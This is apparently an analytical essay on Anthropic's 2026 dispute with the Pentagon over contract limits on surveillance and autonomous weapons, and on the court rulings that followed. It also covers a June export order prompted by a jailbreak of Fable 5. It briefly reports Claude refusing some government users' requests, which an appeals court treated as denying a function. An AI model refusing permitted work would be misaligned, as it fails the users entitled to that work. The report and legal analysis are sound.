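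Anthropic's promise of a smooth transition removed most of the leverage it might have had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the all-lawful-uses clause is worth 10 to the government, and that other suppliers will provide 9 of that once they are in place. Replacing Claude takes seven months, and the military loses 1.5 for each month without a model. If Anthropic stopped supplying immediately, the government would lose 10.5 during the change and gain 9 from the new suppliers, a net loss of 1.5. It would give way if it thought there was less than a 13% chance that Anthropic was bluffing. If Anthropic keeps supplying Claude until the replacements are ready, the government loses nothing during the change and gains 9, so it has no reason to give way, however sincere it thinks Anthropic is.

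Anthropic had strong reasons to make the promise, even though it gave up leverage by doing so. American forces went to war with Iran at the end of February, and suddenly removing a tool they relied on could have got people killed. It would also have supported the Pentagon's claim that depending on Anthropic was dangerous, and might have alarmed hospitals and banks that used Claude. Anthropic may not have been able to switch off a model running inside a classified network, though it could have withheld updates and engineers.

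### What OpenAI agreed to

On the morning of the deadline, OpenAI's Sam Altman told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and that most of the industry shared its limits. That night he announced that OpenAI had signed with the Pentagon. xAI had already reached a deal for classified systems by 23 February, according to a news report that Warren cites, so OpenAI wasn't the first company willing to replace Claude.

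OpenAI announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Tech Policy Press found this perplexing because the first two looked like the same demands that had caused Anthropic's deal to fail. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explains much of the difference in outcome, since OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-uses clause and added limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy.

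| Subject | Anthropic's condition | OpenAI's contract, 28 February | OpenAI's additions, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful national security uses, apart from two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data |
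| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous, given today's reliability | No independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Military intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | Foreign intelligence work allowed under existing rules | Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) need a new agreement |

OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. The requirement to test autonomous systems cites the Pentagon directive by date, but the limit on controlling weapons applies wherever "Department policy requires human control", with no date. A government lawyer could argue that this means whatever the policy is at the time.

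OpenAI relies less on contract terms than on running the model itself. The Pentagon gets access only through the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and staff with security clearance monitor the work. OpenAI argues that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. That is probably true of a missile under heavy jamming, but a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model elsewhere. OpenAI's filters can block a request before anyone argues about the contract, which Anthropic's exclusions alone couldn't do. But this depends on OpenAI being willing to block its customer. Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to CNBC's account of the meeting.

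The additions of 2 March followed heavy public criticism. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about mass surveillance "misleading at best". The new wording covers purchased personal data, the example Amodei had used. But it bars only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, and American agencies have long argued that they collect much of their information on Americans incidentally, while watching foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling files on private citizens from commercial databases as surveillance at all. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract, which it hasn't done.

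The Pentagon thus accepted a written limit on buying Americans' data three days after it dropped Anthropic over a similar demand. The revision was probably a response to the publicity around Anthropic's refusal. If so, the refusal changed what the government agreed to, but a competitor got the contract. The Pentagon may also have found the limit easier to accept from a company that had already conceded the general principle, because it could describe the new wording as restating existing law. OpenAI asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Warren later asked Hegseth whether other companies had received narrower terms than Anthropic was offered.

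### How hard Claude was to replace

Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud when the dispute began, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*. Trump gave agencies six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon allowed itself up to 180 days. Officials were therefore prepared to spend up to half a year using a product they called a danger to national security. They could reply that removing it overnight would have been more dangerous, but that would also show how much they depended on it.

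On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. Oracle joined later that day. The agreements covered networks for secret and more highly classified data, though some companies were still finalising the details. There were fewer replacements for Claude than companies on the list, since several of them mainly provide computers or cloud services, and Reflection hadn't publicly released a model by the time Warren wrote in July.

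The Pentagon signed contracts much faster than it replaced the software. In early June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok far faster.

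Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a strong motive to praise the replacements. An unnamed official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude. But the official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform for the lack of AI agents and email integration, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

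The Pentagon missed its end-of-August deadline for removing Anthropic's products, which were built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that draws on the BBC. The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using them. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carries the BBC's Spanish version.

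Claude could therefore be replaced, but not quickly. Much of the delay seems to have come from rebuilding and testing the systems around the model, which would have taken time even with a better model. A supplier in this position has leverage for some months at most, and Anthropic had promised not to use it.

Breaking Defense noted reports in May that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos was not yet publicly available and had unusually strong hacking abilities. If the reports were accurate, officials made an exception to the ban when no other supplier had an equivalent. A developer with a clear lead in one ability may have more leverage than its share of ordinary office and intelligence work would suggest, but only until rivals catch up.

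Michael concluded instead that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon fell out with its supplier. With several suppliers in place, the Pentagon can much more quickly drop the next one that refuses its terms.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, worth $200 million according to Minevich (2026) in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*. In March, its executives gave a court much larger estimates of the total damage. The figures below come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

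| Business affected | Anthropic's estimate in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million a year |
| Public sector as a whole | More than $500 million a year expected in 2026, most or all of it at risk if defence contractors cut ties |
| Partner that chose a rival's model for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue lost |
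| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million disrupted |
| One paused contract | $15 million |
| Financial technology customer that halved its contract | $5 million lost |
| Whole company in 2026 | "Multiple billions" at risk |

More than 100 business customers had also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. But the four specific commercial cases add up to only about $300 million, and some of that money was delayed rather than lost. The estimate of several billion depended on how many customers would avoid Anthropic entirely because of the designation. Anthropic was also trying to persuade a court that it needed urgent protection, which gave it a reason to emphasise the worst outcomes.

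Anthropic's sales grew, despite fears that they would collapse. By about June its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, more than three times the February figure, and investors valued the company at about $965 billion. In October it filed for a stock market flotation that PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) described as possibly the largest in history.

Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute. But Anthropic was struggling to get enough computing power to meet demand, so other buyers may have taken up the capacity that lost customers would have used. If so, each lost customer cost Anthropic much less than it seemed to in March. A developer with spare capacity and slower growth would have suffered more from the same punishment.

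The refusal also won Anthropic some support. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, overtaking ChatGPT. The ranking shows public interest more than lasting loyalty, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), a trade group whose members include Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI wrote on 4 March, without naming Anthropic, that it was concerned about the use of a supply chain designation in a procurement dispute. Its members had reason to fear similar treatment, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic's two exclusions.

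Anthropic still considers the dispute a serious risk. In its prospectus, it warns of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and says customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning about contracts is plausible, even though companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A bank that builds its systems on Claude would want to know what happens if the government acts against Anthropic again.

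### Whether rivals could have refused together

Employees at OpenAI and Google tried to stop their companies from replacing Anthropic. Late on 26 February, a growing number of them signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. They wrote that the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies to get them to agree to what Anthropic had refused, and was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in".

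Defence officials seem to have seen staff opinion at rival companies as a real threat to the supply of alternatives to Anthropic. According to Axios, they believed that Amodei had written his public refusal partly for engineers at those companies, and feared it would make the companies harder to work with. They thought that if he only wanted to leave, he should have done so quietly.

A joint refusal would have reduced the value of the government's substitutes, but nearly every capable supplier would have had to take part. In the bargaining model, suppose the all-lawful-uses clause is worth 10 to the government and losing the refusing companies' products would reduce its payoff by 5. The shares below are invented.

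| Who refuses | Who can still supply | Share of the value they provide | Government's result | Government gives way if chance of a bluff is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and xAI | 0.9 | 4 | Never |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | xAI | 0.6 | 1 | Never |
| All four | Companies using published models | 0.3 | −2 | 17% |

xAI was very unlikely to join. It had already made its deal, and on the day of the deadline Musk sided with the administration and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". The government could also have turned to published models. On these numbers, a refusal by the three other leading developers would have made the Pentagon's position worse but not bad enough to make it give way. If xAI's model had been much weaker, the result could have been different.

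OpenAI and Google also had a strong incentive to sign with the Pentagon rather than refuse together. If one expected the other to refuse, it could gain more by signing, because it would face less competition for the work. Both had also just seen the Pentagon threaten Anthropic with a punishment far larger than the contract. Staff can offset these incentives if they make signing harmful enough to the company, as Google's employees did in 2018. But that protest grew over months, while the open letter appeared about a day before OpenAI signed.

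Even if OpenAI and Google had held out, Anthropic's promise would have kept Claude running, so the Pentagon could have waited for either company to change its mind or for xAI's model to improve. A joint refusal would have put real pressure on the government only if Anthropic had also been willing to stop supplying Claude while American forces were fighting.

The companies would also have faced a legal risk if they had agreed to refuse together. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within two weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the lawyers had broken antitrust law, even though they were bargaining with a government and called their boycott a political protest. The court had earlier protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants, so developers acting on principle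 rather than for money might have had a better defence, though they would have had to argue it against the same government they had refused.

Each company could lawfully have decided separately to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and public statements by staff or executives could have made that easier. Altman's remarks on the morning of the deadline briefly made such parallel refusals look possible. They have since become less likely because the Pentagon has more suppliers to choose from, so more companies would have to refuse at the same time.

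## The courts on punishing a company that refuses

The Pentagon is free to stop buying from Anthropic, but it can declare the company a supply chain risk only if a law allows it. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under them to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March 2026. It won in California in August and lost in Washington, D.C., in September, so one of the two designations still stands.

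### Two laws on risky suppliers

The older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global supply chain left military computers open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary must find a risk that "an adversary" could sabotage or subvert such a system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

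The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its broader definition of risk became the main issue in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in September 2026. Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available.

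| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the secretaries of the military departments | The head of any federal agency |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology used by the agency or its contractors |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
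| Who must receive notice | Committees of Congress | The company, in advance unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Officials had rarely used these powers in public. Just Security found no public record that the Pentagon had designated any company under § 3252 before Anthropic. A second Just Security article identifies only one company publicly designated a supply chain risk before then, a Swiss firm with alleged Russian ties that lost access to intelligence contracts.

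Section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power over what other agencies buy, or over contractors' work outside national security systems. It therefore couldn't support Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. Congress passed this law in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. Wilfully refusing is a crime that carries up to a year in prison.

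Lawyers disagree about whether the government can use the act to change a product as well as to get it sooner. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have invoked both exceptions, because it had never sold Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons and its usage policy was part of its terms. The government could have replied that it wanted the same product, that Anthropic had already agreed to looser terms for the military than for other customers, and that the rules let officials override the exceptions.

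The government's reply is stronger for contract terms than for the model itself. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had no separate filter that could block a request, and Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked it to do. Deleting the two exclusions from the contract would have required no engineering. But Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some tasks. If the Pentagon had wanted a version without those refusals, Anthropic would have had to make something it didn't sell, and it could have objected to compelled speech, as Apple did against the FBI.

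Trump made a vaguer threat of compulsion on 27 February, warning Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it wasn't helpful while agencies phased out Claude. The government was thus claiming the power to expel Anthropic and to keep it working for six months. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so nobody tested that claim.

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, and no court has ruled on whether it could compel a developer to retrain a model. His threat to use it still affected the litigation. Rita Lin, the judge in California, pointed out that using the act would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. A supplier can be both if an army depends on it and it is unreliable. But officials who expected sabotage would hardly have wanted to force the company to keep supplying its model.

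### The first rulings, in March and April

*Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the announcement "political theater" three days after Hegseth made it. The first ruling seemed to prove it right. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the § 3252 designation and the wider bans while the case continued. She reasoned that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it could stop using Claude. That worry couldn't explain an order that would also stop a federal arts agency from using Claude to design a website.

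The government appealed within days. In the meantime it reportedly complied, letting government employees and contractors use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered Anthropic's other case. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" from leaving the designation in place against judicial interference in how the military obtained vital technology during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, with argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

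National Review was right that this wasn't an approval of the designation, since a court can refuse temporary relief without deciding who should win. But the refusal had a large practical effect. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that contractors still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts. The Pentagon kept moving its work to other suppliers, and had moved most of its classified work by the time the court decided the case in September. Even if Anthropic had won then, it would have regained only the right to compete for business its rivals already had.

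### The August judgment for Anthropic

Lin's final judgment on 27 August went further than her injunction. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing before acting, and had violated § 3252. She rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

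The government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He dated it 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

In court, the government largely gave up this argument. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

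The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. In his memorandum, Michael attributed this distrust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. Their behaviour didn't suggest fear of sabotage. At the February meeting, Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being unsafe. On the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on contract wording. In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

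The government had two incidents to cite. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the complaint to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

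Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and she wrote that it could choose whatever AI supplier it liked. In the bargaining model, her judgment limits the punishment a government can add to a company's lost business, but it doesn't reduce the lost business itself.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other designation

Four weeks later, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority was less receptive to Anthropic's explanations of the two incidents. In their view, Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and the dispute over the military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended".

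The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so as to "deny" its function, and Anthropic argued that this meant hostile tampering. The majority held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. It did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, so on this reading it manipulates Claude in a way that can deny a function the military wants.

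The wording gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. It also used broader words in 2018 than in 2010, replacing "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". That difference let the majority say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

Anthropic also argued that it had no kill switch. In a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), it told the court that it couldn't see or control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and that the Pentagon could test them first. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, without saying that it could control a deployed one. It added that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Pentagon could keep an old version that it had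 tested and trusted, but within a year that version would be far behind what its adversaries had.

This is a reasonable description of how AI suppliers keep influence over their customers. A missile maker has little control over a missile after delivery, but an AI developer's customer needs a new model every few months and has to take what the developer has trained. Testing helps, but no set of tests can cover every order a commander might give.

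The problem with the majority's definition is that it covers every AI supplier, since every developer trains its own models. OpenAI itself runs its model for the Pentagon, which gives it more technical control over the model's use than Anthropic had. If the ability to deny a function creates the risk, OpenAI creates at least as much of it. Anthropic differed in that it had refused a contract term and Hegseth no longer trusted it. The definition therefore leaves the secretary to decide which suppliers to exclude.

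The majority also gave Hegseth discretion to make "a clean break" without first examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a narrower solution. Lin had found no evidence in the record that the Pentagon considered one. Hegseth had also skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires, citing urgency, although the Pentagon then allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. Lin had found the procedural errors under § 3252 harmful.

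### Refusing a contract term and free speech

The two courts disagreed most directly about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company that makes this claim has to show that the law protects what it said, that the government did it serious harm, and that the speech caused the harm. The D.C. Circuit agreed with Anthropic on the first two points but found no causal link. It relied on the order of events, as the long extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic had rejected the all-lawful-uses clause.

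Hegseth's post of 27 February attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology". The majority thought that such language was seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official act was lawful, and that the post was mainly about the clause Anthropic had refused.

The order of events is good evidence that Anthropic's earlier advocacy didn't cause the designation. It is weaker evidence about the final week, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. The D.C. Circuit majority also had less to explain than Lin did, because it was judging only the exclusion under § 4713. A contract dispute can easily explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. But Lin was also judging Hegseth's attempt to stop Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic and Trump's ban on Claude at the Treasury, which a contract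 dispute can't easily explain.

Under the September ruling, the government can't lawfully punish another developer for publicly campaigning against autonomous weapons. But if that developer refuses to sign a contract that would allow them, the First Amendment gives it no right to keep the government's business and, in this court's view, no protection from being labelled a security risk.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

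At the hearing in May, Henderson called the Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that § 4713 didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't need to decide the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the reverse of her view and probably a slip.

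Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words near it, such as sabotage and maliciously adding a function, which describe things an enemy does in secret. She therefore took it to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had acted openly. It wrote its restrictions into a contract, the Pentagon worked under them for months, and Anthropic then declined to remove them. She concluded that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

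She also considered the company that replaced Anthropic, which would have to agree to the Pentagon's next demand or "risk being designated a national security threat". The Pentagon wouldn't need to carry out the threat often, because a supplier that has watched the Anthropic case can work out the consequences of refusing before anyone mentions a designation. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of its sales, but a developer that earned half its revenue from defence contractors probably couldn't.

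Other critics share her concern. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, calls the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the records of Congress show that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

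On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and conflicts with Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Appeals courts grant very few of these requests, so three examples make a rehearing plausible but not clearly likely. Until the court acts, the designation under § 4713 remains in force.

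### Who should decide

The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a company that refuses and don't settle whether the company should have refused. The government holds that control over military operations belongs to the military and not to a technology company, as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued after the April ruling. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, stating that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

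As an example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the exclusions. An officer facing a sudden attack by hundreds of drones might then have to wait for a civilian in San Francisco to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any operational role beyond its usage policy, and the company may have thought it was being flexible by offering exceptions at all. But unforeseen emergencies will sometimes arise under any fixed rule, and voters can't remove the executive who then has to decide what to do.

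Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more limited version of the argument, that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that the military depends on shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer, who works at a think tank allied with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. More than a dozen groups supported Anthropic, among them former service secretaries and retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic theologians. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right, but notably, people who had run the armed forces didn't see Anthropic's refusal as an attempt to take command of them.

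The argument from accountability justifies the Pentagon in choosing another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The argument gives less support to punishing the company. Voters also elect Congress, which wrote the limits on when a secretary can designate a supplier. Congress could require AI developers by law to serve the military on the government's terms, but it hasn't. If Henderson's reading of § 4713 is correct, Hegseth overrode Congress as well as a private company.

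Anthropic's two exclusions also need different defences. The company told the Pentagon that its proposals came from understanding how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, because the developer probably knows more than the buyer about when the model makes mistakes, and refusing a use on those grounds doesn't usurp the government's authority.

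Refusing to assist with mass surveillance is harder to defend in this way. Amodei objected partly because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. This is an opinion about what the law should be, and legislatures normally settle such questions. Anthropic's best answer is that accountability works poorly for secret programmes. Voters can't punish officials for surveillance they don't know about, and a government that can assemble a file on every journalist and opposition politician has a tool against the people who are supposed to hold it to account. This is a strong reason for a company not to take part, though it doesn't give the company the right to make surveillance policy for the country.

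A refusal is also easier to justify when other suppliers are available. If five companies can do the work, one that declines keeps itself out of something it objects to and the elected government can still carry out its policy, whereas a sole supplier's refusal decides the policy for everyone. Other suppliers also reduce a developer's leverage, so its claim to refuse is strongest when refusing changes least. Anthropic was close to that position in February 2026, because it was offering to keep Claude running until its rivals could take over.

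### Irrevocable rights to use a model

The government can also try to prevent later refusals through contract terms. In March 2026, about a week after the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, circulated a draft clause for AI suppliers. The clause would require them to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose. It would also bar a system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

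An irrevocable licence stops a developer from withdrawing permission after it learns how an agency is using its model. The ban on refusals applies to the model's behaviour, so a developer might have to remove safeguards it had trained into the model. This would achieve part of what Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act, with much less legal doubt because the developer would have agreed to the terms.

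The licence's value depends on where the model runs. If an agency has a copy on its own classified network, it can keep using that copy even if the developer objects. If the model runs on the developer's servers, permission to use it is worth little unless the developer must also keep the servers running. In either case, a licence for the current model doesn't oblige the developer to supply the next one.

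Even so, a frozen model can remove most of a developer's leverage while the government looks for a substitute. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the military lost 1.5 a month during seven months without a model, or 10.5 in total. That was slightly more than the 9 it gained from new suppliers, so it had some reason to give way. If an irrevocable licence let it keep a version 80% as useful as an up-to-date one, it would lose only 0.3 a month, or 2.1 in total, and finish 6.9 ahead. It would then have no reason to give way, even if the developer immediately stopped sending updates and engineers.

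These terms are easier to defend than a designation, because the developer knows about them before it signs and can decline without being called a threat to national security. But a developer that is content with an agency's current plans and worried about later ones would have to turn down the whole contract at the start, when the agency doesn't yet depend on its model and can easily choose another.

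## The June 2026 export order, and whether a developer can leave home

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic strengthened a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. The supply chain designation had restricted who could buy from Anthropic, but this order in effect took two products off the market worldwide. A developer that wanted to escape such orders would have to leave the United States, which is much harder than leaving a foreign market.

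### From a jailbreak to an export order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against that use. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject.

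The two sides describe the next day differently. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

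The letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* account that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

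### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations also let it tell a particular company that the company needs a licence for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public notice.

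American export law can also apply inside the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic therefore needed a licence before it could let a French student in Boston or an Indian researcher on its own staff use Fable 5, unless they were permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut out everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

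Business customers would have struggled to do the checking for Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal software may send requests to a model automatically, including on behalf of foreign employees and contractors.

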